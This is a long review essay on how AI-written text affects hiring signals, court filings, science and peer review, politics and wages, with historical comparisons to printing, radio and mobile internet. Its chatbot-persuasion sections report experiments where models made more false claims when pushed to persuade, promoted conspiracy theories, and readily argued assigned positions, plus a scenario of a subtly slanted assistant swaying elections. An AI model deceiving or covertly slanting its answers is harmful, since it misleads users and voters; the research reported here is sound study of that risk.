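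In April 2023 Freelancer gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a tailored letter. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined how employers on the site responded. In a version revised in November 2026, which draws on 5 million letters, the correlation between tailoring and an employer's reply falls by 52% after the launch. Workers used the tool for only 17% of letters, but employers could not see which ones, so letters written without it lost value too. Experienced employers discounted tailoring the most.

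Employers turned to workers' reputation scores instead, and the correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22%. This favours workers with a record over newcomers. Reputation may also be a poor substitute for letters, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything else employers could see about a worker, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Even so, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed within the first five months.

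### When AI makes applications more informative

The example of the able and less able workers assumed that AI helps the weak most. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show that the opposite can happen. In their model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, the writer's expertise, a boost from AI and some luck. The effect on readers depends on the covariance between expertise and the boost, which is positive if experts gain more from AI and negative if novices do. These invented scores show the possibilities:

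| | Expert's pitch | Novice's pitch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| AI adds 5 for the expert and 20 for the novice | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| AI adds 30 for the expert and 10 for the novice | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| AI adds nothing for the expert and 60 for the novice | 60 | 100 | −40 |

AI hides the expert in the second row but makes the novice easier to spot in the third. The last row is also informative, because a reader who knows about the pattern can pick the lower score. Cowgill and colleagues prove that AI improves readers' judgements only if the covariance is far enough from zero in either direction. A slightly positive covariance is not enough, because some people get a larger boost for reasons unrelated to expertise, which adds noise.

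The researchers then asked job candidates and entrepreneurs to write pitches with and without ChatGPT, and asked employers and investors to judge the writers' expertise. AI made the pitches better and more alike, and the judges' errors grew by 4–9%. When the writers came from countries where English is not the main language, AI helped experts more than novices and the judges became more accurate, perhaps because clumsy English had been hiding what the experts knew.

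In *Does AI Cheapen Talk? (Bo Cowgill Pt. 1)*, Bo Cowgill gave Benzell and Fradkin a further reason for the usual result. Good candidates already get top scores on many tests, so AI can only raise the scores of weaker ones. A task on which good candidates can still improve might let experts use AI to pull ahead, as he thinks trained artists do with image generators. The damage therefore comes partly from what employers ask for, which they can change.

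### Self-represented people in American courts

Unlike an employer, who can ignore a letter, a court has to deal with every case. Americans have had the right to sue without a lawyer since 1789, but until recently the paperwork kept most of them from trying. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about two decades, people representing themselves accounted for roughly 11% of cases. In the 2025 fiscal year their share reached 16.8%, and the number of their cases rose from an earlier average of 23,210 to 41,490.

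This is the pattern we would expect if AI made complaints easier to write. Growth was strong in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened. There was almost none in patent and securities cases, which need experts and long preparation. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 200 complaints from each year since 2019, including some by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, and 18% of those from early 2026.

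Each case also creates more work. Courts log every motion, reply and order, and by the spring of 2025 self-represented cases were generating 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Most of the increase came from more cases, but entries per case also rose, from 16.9 to 23.3. In cases where both sides had lawyers, they rose from 18.2 to 22.5, which may be the start of a contest between the two sides. Judges have little room to respond, because Congress fixes their number and current guidance bars them from using AI to draft opinions.

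AI remains the most likely main cause of the rise, though Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy cannot prove it. They acknowledge this, since everyone got access to the chatbots at once, which left no comparison group. The critic suggests two other causes. One is debt, because people who fall behind on payments get sued and cannot afford lawyers. But almost all the growth came from people who were suing, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. The other is that federal agencies retreated from enforcing consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which left people to bring their own cases. That may well explain part of the jump in 2025, but the share had already reached 14.5% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. The critic also has reason to distrust AI detectors, but this one raised only one false alarm in 800 older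 complaints, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human legal writing for AI.

Case results barely changed as filings rose, although they should have got worse if AI mainly encouraged hopeless cases. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed 60% before the arrival of AI and 63% after it. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. Cases took no longer to finish. *Artificial Access to Justice* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise in filings, but judges were more likely to dismiss the complaints that looked AI-written, which made up about 14% of those tested. The two findings are compatible, because a minority of weaker complaints need not change the overall figures much.

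Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Judges dismissed about two and a half more cases for each additional settlement. Some of the people who settled would probably have got nothing without AI, which is a real gain in access to the law, though the data do not include what they received. Levy is cautious about calling it justice, pointing out in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that people without lawyers still very rarely win.

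### More papers, and less to learn from the prose

Science depends on volunteers to review papers, and the supply of papers is growing much faster than the supply of volunteers. The International Conference on Machine Learning received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, though interest in AI would have raised that number anyway. The management journal *Organization Science* is a better test of the effect of AI writing. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), some of whom edit the journal, studied its submissions in *More Versus Better*. In *More Versus Better, Part III*, a summary by the journal's AI Task Force, they report that submissions have risen 42% since the launch of ChatGPT, mostly because of AI-written text of lower quality. Editors reject the great majority of AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers.

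Some of the growth in papers is close to worthless. The American health survey NHANES publishes data that anyone can search for a link between one habit and one disease. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites other researchers' counts, in which such papers increased about 47-fold around the time language models became widely available. Hundreds of them tested a link that another paper had already tested.

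The best-known estimate of how much AI raises scientific output is probably too high. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before review) in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025). After a researcher's first apparent use of AI, output was 36% higher on a server for mathematics, physics and computing, 53% higher in biology and 60% higher in the social sciences and law. But Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) that dating first use by a researcher's first flagged paper can produce an apparent rise even when output hasn't changed. By definition, the month before that paper has no flagged papers. If a detector flagged a fifth of papers at random, that month would average a fifth fewer papers than usual, and the return to normal would look like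 a 25% rise.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepted that the distortion is real and tried methods that avoid it. One gave a rise of 17–25% between early 2022 and early 2024, and another, designed to err on the low side, gave about 7%. They do not claim that AI caused either rise. The data end in June 2024, before today's much more capable models.

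Their finding about quality is more worrying, and the dispute over dates does not affect it. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference for papers written without AI, but with a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. This resembles the last row of the table of pitches, where the better-looking text comes from the weaker author. A reviewer who still treats sophisticated writing as a good sign will make more mistakes than one who ignores it. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will fall back on the fame of the author or university, much as employers on Freelancer fell back on reputation.

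The same study also found benefits. Output rose most among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, which suggests that AI makes it easier to write papers in English, although the problem with dates affects these figures too. AI users also cited more books, as well as newer and less famous work, contrary to the common worry that chatbots would direct everyone to the same few classics. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), which covers about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, likewise reports signs that scientific culture is resilient. However, it measures vocabulary and the density of technical terms, which can stay the same while the quality of findings declines.

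Reviewers use AI as well, and forbidding it changes little. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at a 2026 machine learning conference that banned some reviewers from using AI and let others use it only to understand papers and polish their reviews. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the looser rule. Reviews under the looser rule were slightly longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. But in a later survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using AI anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted to a forbidden use, such as asking AI to assess the paper. Because so many reviewers broke the rules, the experiment is good evidence about the effects of the two policies but much weaker evidence about the effects of AI itself.

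### Could shared knowledge collapse?

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) is about what people learn rather than what they write. It starts from the fact that a good decision needs both general and personal knowledge. An investor, for example, has to understand how shares and bonds work and how much risk he or she can bear. People usually learn both together, and some of the general knowledge reaches others through conversation, teaching and publication. Nobody is paid for that benefit to others, so people study less than would be best for everyone. An AI adviser that supplies the personal knowledge gives them even less reason to study.

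A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could end badly. A community's stock of general knowledge stands at 100. A fifth of it goes out of date each year, and people replace it by studying. Those who study make decisions worth 100 but spend effort worth 30, for a net 70. If an AI adviser then gives people 80% of the value of a good decision with no study, everyone stops studying because 80 is better than 70.

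But now nobody replaces the knowledge that goes out of date. In the second year the stock falls to 80, and the AI's advice, which draws on it, is worth 64. Studying would raise the value of a person's decisions from 64 to 80, a gain of 16, at a cost of 30, so no individual has a reason to start again. After ten years the stock is about 11 and the advice is worth 9.

A weaker adviser does less damage. If it supplied only half the value, studying would still add 50, more than the 30 needed to make it worthwhile, so people would continue. But the community would be more fragile. If a war or a budget cut pushed the stock below 60, studying would add less than 30, people would stop and the same slide would begin. In this example, an adviser that supplies more than 70% of the value leads to collapse from any starting point.

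Acemoglu and colleagues derive the same pattern with more general mathematics, provided that people cut back their learning sharply when AI improves. In their model, better ways of pooling what people know always help, but more accurate personal advice from AI helps only up to a point. A summary from MIT's Stone Center concludes that, once knowledge has fallen too far, regulators should halt such AI for a time and then cap its accuracy permanently. That is a drastic step to base on a model, because losing accurate advice about their health or money would harm people immediately.

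The evidence for the first step of this decline is decent, but evidence for the later steps is missing. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that programmers ask and answer fewer questions on the website Stack Overflow, and that people read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects that ChatGPT handles well. Programmers may be asking fewer questions because they no longer repeat ones that have already been answered.

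Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, so no older people are around to pass on what they know. The model also leaves out people whose job is to produce general knowledge. Universities and research grants exist largely because individuals would otherwise produce too little of it, and salaried scientists do not stop working when chatbots improve. AI now also adds to general knowledge itself, as it did with the proof of the local smoothing conjecture. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension, where knowledge shrinks to a low level instead of vanishing, but the danger disappears if AI can fully replace human discovery. The model is most convincing about local and practical knowledge that nobody is paid to produce and that AI cannot discover itself.

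### What might restore the balance

Now that submissions take little effort to write, the obvious remedy is to charge a fee. Suppose that publication is worth £1,000 to a researcher, and that a journal accepts 30% of careful papers and 2% of careless ones. Submitting a careful paper is then worth £300 on average, and submitting a careless one £20. A £50 fee would deter the careless papers, while careful authors would still gain £250 on average. Unlike the effort that writing used to take, however, a fee is hardest on the poor, and £50 is a lot of money for researchers in some countries.

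Existing charges have not prevented the overload. American federal courts charge $405 to file a case, though they can waive the fee for people who cannot pay, and self-represented filings still nearly doubled. Freelancer limits free members to 6 bids a month and sells 100 for $8.95, yet tailored letters on the site still lost half their value to employers. Limiting the number of bids saves readers time but does not make each letter more informative. A much higher court fee would exclude the people whom AI has recently enabled to file.

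Identity checks would help against the fraud that Schneier and Sanders fear most, in which a lobbyist uses AI to pose as thousands of citizens. Such checks would do little for the courts, because plaintiffs already give their names. Cohen-Sasson also found that AI-written complaints came disproportionately from first-time filers, so a few serial litigants are not causing the increase.

Live tests, such as interviews or supervised tasks, make applicants demonstrate the skill. The evidence for them is indirect. In experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, employers and investors were 6–9% keener to obtain costlier information, such as background checks, when candidates could use ChatGPT. But testing 60 applicants for an hour each takes 60 hours, which is reasonable for a permanent post but not for a $100 web page. An employer can test only a shortlist, but still has to choose who goes on it, and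 the easiest way to choose is by reputation.

AI screening costs far less, but it is bad at identifying who wrote a text. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on about 50,000 peer reviews, in which the detectors often labelled a person's own review as AI-written because AI had polished the wording. At a large conference, even a low error rate would lead to hundreds of false accusations.

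Using AI to check the content is more promising. Kim and colleagues describe a randomised study of over 20,000 reviews at another machine learning conference in 2025, in which some reviewers received automated comments on their drafts. About 27% of those reviewers revised their reviews, and judges who did not know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. Human review is also less reliable than its defenders tend to assume. In an earlier experiment, researchers planted an error in a paper, and only one of 79 human reviews mentioned it. GPT-4 could find some errors of this kind.

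Courts have been slower to try any of this, partly because a wrong decision can make someone lose their home. Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use AI more freely, or sending simple cases to magistrates or a new lower court. Sherman reports in *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* that judges in a new group, the Judicial AI Consortium, also want courts to change how they manage cases, and not make it harder for people without lawyers to bring them.

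## What new media did to politics, from printing to AI

Judges and journal editors have to deal with the AI-written text people send them, but voters can ignore political messages, and most do, so it is less obvious that AI-written text harms politics. Pessimists expect it to because a society governs itself partly through public argument, and AI lets anyone produce arguments, true or false, in almost unlimited amounts. People made similar predictions about printing, radio and the internet. Economists have since measured some of the effects of each, usually by comparing places that the new medium reached early or easily with similar places that it did not.

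### Printing, prosperity and persecution

Johannes Gutenberg developed the printing press in Mainz around 1450. By 1500 printers had set up presses in about 200 European cities, and the price of books had fallen by two thirds. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, found that those cities grew about 20 percentage points more over the next century than similar cities without a press, though they had grown no faster in the century before.

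Printers might still have chosen cities with good prospects, so Dittmar also estimated the effect using each city's distance from Mainz. The recipe for casting metal type was a trade secret, and nearly all the early printers were Germans with some link to Gutenberg's circle. Cities near Mainz therefore tended to get presses first, whatever their prospects. This comparison gives a gain of 78 points, which would make printing responsible for about two thirds of all urban growth in sixteenth-century Europe. That is hard to believe, and the margin of error ranges from almost no effect to a tripling of a city's population, so the lower estimate is safer. Dittmar thinks printed manuals on arithmetic and bookkeeping helped merchants, since ports gained far more than other cities.

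Presses also printed religious propaganda. Martin Luther became the first best-selling author, and historians doubt that the Reformation could have spread without printing. In the wars that followed between Catholics and Protestants, armies ruined many prosperous cities. Leiden, for example, lost a third of its people after Spanish forces besieged it. During the sixteenth century, German cities with early presses grew hardly faster than other German cities, and Dutch ones grew more slowly than their neighbours. Dittmar suggests that printing helped to cause the wars, and that the wars may have cancelled its economic benefits in these places.

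Witch trials are a more disturbing case. Europeans had long believed in witches but seldom prosecuted them. In 1487 the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published *Malleus Maleficarum*, a handbook that described witches as a satanic conspiracy and taught judges how to interrogate and convict them. Printers issued it in nearly thirty editions. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half.

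Sociologists who compared 553 Central European cities found that the odds of a city's first trial were about 30% higher when printers had issued three editions of the book in the previous ten years rather than one. This is weak evidence about printing, because the number of recent editions was the same for every city in a given year, so anything else that changed over time could explain the link. Cities close to the book's printers were no more likely to hold trials, but cities were more likely to start once their neighbours had, which suggests that officials copied one another as well as the book.

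Printing also spread the opposing view. The physician Johann Weyer attacked witch trials in a 1563 book, and the Jesuit Friedrich Spee did the same in 1631. But courts in parts of Europe kept executing people for witchcraft for more than a century after Spee's book, so the correction came far more slowly than the harm.

### Radio before and after the Nazis controlled it

Around 1930, how well a German family could hear the radio depended partly on its distance from a transmitter. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses these differences in reception to compare areas. While the democratic Weimar government controlled broadcasting and slanted political news against the Nazis, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with good reception. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his party used the radio in its campaign for the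 5 March election. According to an earlier version of the paper, Nazi control of the radio fully undid the effect of the Weimar broadcasts in one month.

German radio had the same transmitters and listeners under the Weimar Republic and under the Nazis. State control of broadcasting helped the republic for a few years, but it also gave the Nazis the whole network when they came to power. Anyone who proposes to protect democracy by putting a new medium under central control has to consider who might control it after the next election.

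The effect of broadcasts also depended on listeners' existing beliefs. Once the Nazis were in power, their broadcasts led more people to commit antisemitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities. Adena and colleagues found that this propaganda worked best where antisemitism had historically been high and backfired where it had been low.

These comparisons show how much radio reception mattered between one area and another, but they don't explain the national result. The Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.4% in July 1932, while the party's opponents controlled the radio. Radio that favoured the republic could slow the Nazis in some towns, but it could not save the republic during an economic depression.

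Radio also added to the violence of the 1994 Rwandan genocide. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with good and bad reception of a station that urged listeners to attack the Tutsi minority. He attributed about 10% of the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the broadcasts. By this estimate, the broadcasts did enormous harm, but most of the violence had other causes.

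### Mobile internet and trust in government

Third-generation (3G) mobile networks were the first to let people browse the web freely and watch videos on their phones. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020) matched the spread of these networks with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. In an average region, 39% of the population gained access over the decade. That increase in access lowered the share of people with confidence in their national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%, and raised the share who thought the government corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77%.

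Several checks suggest that the networks caused the change. Trust did not start falling before 3G arrived. Companies were slower to build networks in regions with frequent lightning, which damages the equipment, and a comparison based on lightning strikes confirmed the main result. 3G also did not affect confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without going online. But the effect is modest, since 2.5 points in a decade could explain only a small part of any large collapse in trust.

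The effect of 3G on trust also depended on the government. Trust fell only where the state left the internet uncensored, and it fell most where the state controlled newspapers and television. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised trust. Corruption scandals worsened people's opinion of the government more in regions with 3G than in those without it. So at least some of the people who lost trust were learning something true about their government.

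A fall in trust can be a gain. Suppose a country has ten mayors, of whom four are honest and six steal. Residents cannot check, so everyone thinks there is a 60% chance that their local mayor is honest. Then phones let people see the accounts. Trust rises to 100% in the four honest towns and falls to zero in the other six. Average trust therefore falls from 60% to 40%. Voters can now remove the thieves and keep the honest mayors, even though a pollster would report a crisis of confidence.

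Now suppose that all ten mayors are honest. In four towns people learn this from their phones, and in the other six they believe false rumours of theft. Average trust again falls from 60% to 40%, but this time voters remove six honest mayors. Anyone who cites falling trust as a sign of decline therefore has to show that the government deserved more trust than it got.

Guriev and colleagues could not measure how much false stories contributed to their result, but their election data suggest that accurate information explains only part of it. Across 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies, a decade of 3G expansion reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 points in an average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had only been learning about corruption, they could have turned to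 any party with a clean record. However, 3G also reduced populists' vote share when they were in government.

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (2023), by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, covers 496 articles. Benefits such as higher political participation appeared mainly in autocracies and emerging democracies, while harms such as polarisation, populism and falling trust were more pronounced in established democracies. This may be because people with a free press already know much of what they could learn about their rulers online, so they gain less from the internet but still suffer its divisive effects. The review is limited as evidence of decline because many of the articles report only correlations, and because it counts any fall in trust as a harm.

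### What chatbots do to opinions

Unlike earlier media, which carried messages that people had composed in advance, a chatbot composes its own and can answer each person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nearly 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved opinions by about 9 points on average. With GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, a conversation was 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A month after one of the experiments, 36–42% of the effect remained.

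The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than 1 point, which should reduce the common fear of propaganda designed for each voter. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. It found no clear benefit from conversation either, but Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger experiments are better evidence on that.

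The AI was less accurate under the most persuasive settings. When the researchers told a version of GPT-4o to argue from facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods do not seem to explain the persuasion, because a model told to invent evidence made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An honest chatbot might therefore persuade as well as a dishonest one, but someone who cares only about winning has little reason to make a chatbot accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinion by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

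Opinions about candidates are harder to change than opinions about policies, but chatbots have shifted them in experiments. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment that Hause Lin and colleagues ran on more than 2,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, chatbots moved people towards the candidate they liked less in all three countries the team studied. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect in a real campaign could differ.

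Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with a campaign's video advertisement in August 2025. They measured support for a proposal to let immigrants without legal status pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. The advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated video. Chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, and models from all four companies in the test beat the advertisement. An earlier experiment with an older model had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

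The comparison favours the chatbots, because the video lasted a minute at most and a typical conversation lasted seven turns. The researchers also measured opinions immediately afterwards, when both effects would be strongest. The experiment shows that a chatbot can be more persuasive than an advertisement once it has someone's attention, but television advertisements also reach people who did not choose to watch them.

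### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

The same ability can make people better informed. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory explain their evidence to a chatbot, which replied to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Earlier attempts at correction had often failed, perhaps because few people have the patience or knowledge to answer a believer's particular points.

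However, Costello and colleagues (2026) reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* that a chatbot told to promote a conspiracy theory was about as effective as one told to refute it. A later corrective conversation undid the damage. Whether such conversations make the public better or worse informed therefore depends heavily on the instructions people give the chatbot.

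A chatbot's persuasiveness also depends on whether people consider it fair. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of mistaken beliefs about economics. Participants changed their minds less when the researchers first described the chatbot as politically biased. Such distrust could protect voters from a partisan chatbot, but a politician could also accuse chatbots of bias to stop supporters from believing accurate corrections.

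AI can also improve political arguments without changing people's views. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each of a series of divisive online conversations an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views in public, but neither changed position on the policy they discussed. The result is encouraging for a pessimist worried about polarisation, though people would have to choose to use such an assistant when they are angry.

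### AI in real elections

There is still no good evidence that AI-made content has decided a national election. The example cited most often is Slovakia's election of September 2023. In the last days of the campaign, when the law restricted media coverage of it, a fake recording circulated in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss buying votes. His party had been close to first place in the polls and lost by about 5 points. The timing left little chance to rebut the recording, but nobody can tell how many votes it changed. Late shifts in opinion and ordinary polling errors could also explain the result.

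For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world. Half involved no intent to deceive, as when a candidate used AI to translate a speech. They argue that most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. A campaign can mislead people with an old photograph and a false caption, and supply was never the main limit on how much of this material people believed.

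AI-generated political advertising became far more common in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026) reports that spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount. The ratio is so large mainly because the implied 2024 figure was only about $60,000. The $187 million would be less than 2% of the roughly $10.8 billion that AdImpact, an advertising tracker, had projected for political advertising over the whole election cycle.

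Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, while others made fakes of real people, including one of a Texas Senate candidate delivering an invented monologue. According to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026), researchers had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by mid-October, and more than 70% of them had no AI disclosure. Groups close to the Republican Party paid for about 90% of the AI advertising, yet Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Dominating AI advertising was therefore not enough to win, although Republicans might have lost by more without it.

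### Who controls the assistants

The main weakness of persuasive chatbots as a campaign tool is that few voters want to spend nine minutes arguing with one. Suppose a million people vote in an election. If a campaign gets 1% of them to talk to its chatbot and 3% of those people switch sides, it gains 300 votes. If 30% of voters ask a general AI assistant about the election, and a slight slant in its answers persuades 1% of them to switch, 3,000 votes change sides. That changes the margin by 6,000 votes, or 0.6 percentage points. The assistant could decide a close election, even though each of its conversations is less persuasive.

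The greater risk may therefore come from assistants that people already trust for other purposes. Chen and colleagues warn that someone who gained control of such systems could use them for mass persuasion. In their first experiment, the models agreed to argue for the assigned position in every conversation. This suggests that the models' own safeguards would do little to prevent a covert campaign, although arguing about the minimum wage is a normal part of politics and not alarming in itself.

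The German case makes this concern more serious, because a few companies run the most popular assistants and a government might put pressure on all of them at once. It could also use AI to monitor its critics. But voters today have more alternatives than German radio listeners had in 1933. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of its replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly equal to a version of GPT-4o from 2024. A government would therefore struggle to monopolise persuasive AI. For the same reason, it is hard to keep such AI from extremists, who would find their most receptive audience wherever people already distrust or hate one another.

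People may also need longer to adapt than optimists hope. The effect of 3G on trust stayed about the same size from 2008 to 2017, so the public showed no sign of learning to discount what it saw online. Young people reacted less than older people, perhaps because they had more practice. AI models change quickly, so people have less time to learn. Chen and colleagues began testing leading models in August 2025 and had to run another experiment in November because three of the four companies had already released newer models. An electoral authority that waits for such experiments before writing its rules will usually be regulating models that voters have stopped using.

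## Who gains when machines replace workers

AI may change a society more through people's jobs than through what they read. Radio, for example, could not save the Weimar Republic once a depression had put millions of Germans out of work. Pessimists fear that AI will make most people poorer while the owners of the machines get rich. Optimists reply that people have feared this for more than two centuries, during which wages have risen many times over. Both sides can cite Britain's Industrial Revolution, because by the most widely used estimates pay there hardly rose for two generations and then rose quickly.

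### A model of tasks and pay

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe production as a set of tasks that either people or machines perform. When machines take over people's tasks, demand for labour falls, which they call the displacement effect. But machines also make goods cheaper, which leaves people more money to spend on things that still need workers. They call this the productivity effect. Inventions also create new tasks, such as repairing the machines, and these raise demand for labour directly.

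In the simplest version, buyers spend the same amount on every task, so labour's share of income equals its share of tasks. Suppose that workers do all 100 tasks and earn the whole of an income of 100. Machines then take over 40 tasks, and output rises by 20%. Workers now earn 60% of 120, which is 72, and the owners of the machines get the other 48. Society is richer by 20, but workers have lost 28. In general,

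new wage bill = old wage bill × (1 − share of tasks lost) × (1 + growth in output)

| Tasks that machines take | Rise in output | New wage bill (old = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 72 |
| 40% | 67% | 100 |
| 40% | 100% | 120 |
| 10% | 5% | 94.5 |
| 10% | 20% | 108 |

To earn 100 again from an output of 120, workers would have to do about 83% of all tasks. New tasks would therefore have to lift their share from 60% to 83%, restoring more than half of the share they lost. If the new tasks also raised output, fewer would be needed.

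Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace a worker but add little to output. Supermarket self-checkout may be one, since customers do the scanning and the shop saves only a little. A mediocre AI can therefore hurt workers more than an excellent one that does the same tasks, although an excellent one would probably take over more tasks.

The assumption of equal spending probably makes the model too pessimistic when the work left to people is essential. If AI reads a hospital's scans for almost nothing, the hospital still has to employ nurses, and their pay takes up a larger share of its budget.

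### Spinners and weavers

The effect of machines on workers depends heavily on which tasks the machines take over, as the British cotton industry shows. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795. Many people who spun at home lost their work, but the plentiful cheap yarn created work for weavers. Weaving was still done by hand, and people could learn it easily and do it at home. By one account, weavers in the 1780s and 1790s earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

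When machines replaced the weavers, they had no similar alternative. A handloom weaver's average weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. A parliamentary committee calculated that a week's earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, but only 103 pounds by the early 1820s. Cotton factories employed just 11,000 weavers in 1820. They preferred women and children, who cost less, and many men hated factory discipline. More than 200,000 people were still weaving by hand in the early 1830s.

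Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for the fall in handloom weavers' pay, but the dates suggest that it caused only part of the early fall. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. By the mid-1820s a power loom worked up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom. Even at that speed, the looms of 1820 would have replaced only about 106,000 of the 240,000 weavers. Pay had already been falling for years by then, while newcomers kept joining the trade. The power loom better explains why pay never recovered.

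The weavers also had little power to defend themselves. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and until 1824 the law banned workers from joining together to bargain for higher pay. In 1819 cavalry charged a crowd in Manchester that was demanding political reform, killing up to 18 people.

### Engels' pause

Many historians think that most British workers, not only weavers, gained little from early industry. Allen (2009) used the term *Engels' pause* for the decades when output per worker rose much faster than real wages. The name refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of factory towns in 1845.

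| Period | Rise in output per worker | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Over the whole 120 years, output per worker rose about 2.8-fold and wages 2.5-fold, so workers eventually received most of the gain, though someone who started work in 1790 would probably have died before then.

Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. The new technology required machines, canals and houses, but workers saved almost nothing, so the money had to come from profits and rents. The rate of profit doubled, from about 10% to over 20%, and capitalists saved about a fifth of what they earned. By the middle of the century, he argues, these profits had paid for enough investment for wages to keep up with output.

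Acemoglu and Johnson give more credit to new tasks and politics. From the 1830s, railways needed drivers, clerks and repair workers. British firms later copied American methods that used standard parts, which made unskilled workers more productive. Workers also gained the vote and the right to bargain through unions, which let them claim some of the profits. Parliament had begun to respond earlier. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* mentions the 1833 Factory Act, which sent inspectors to enforce limits on child labour, and the repeal in the 1840s of the Corn Laws, which had kept food expensive.

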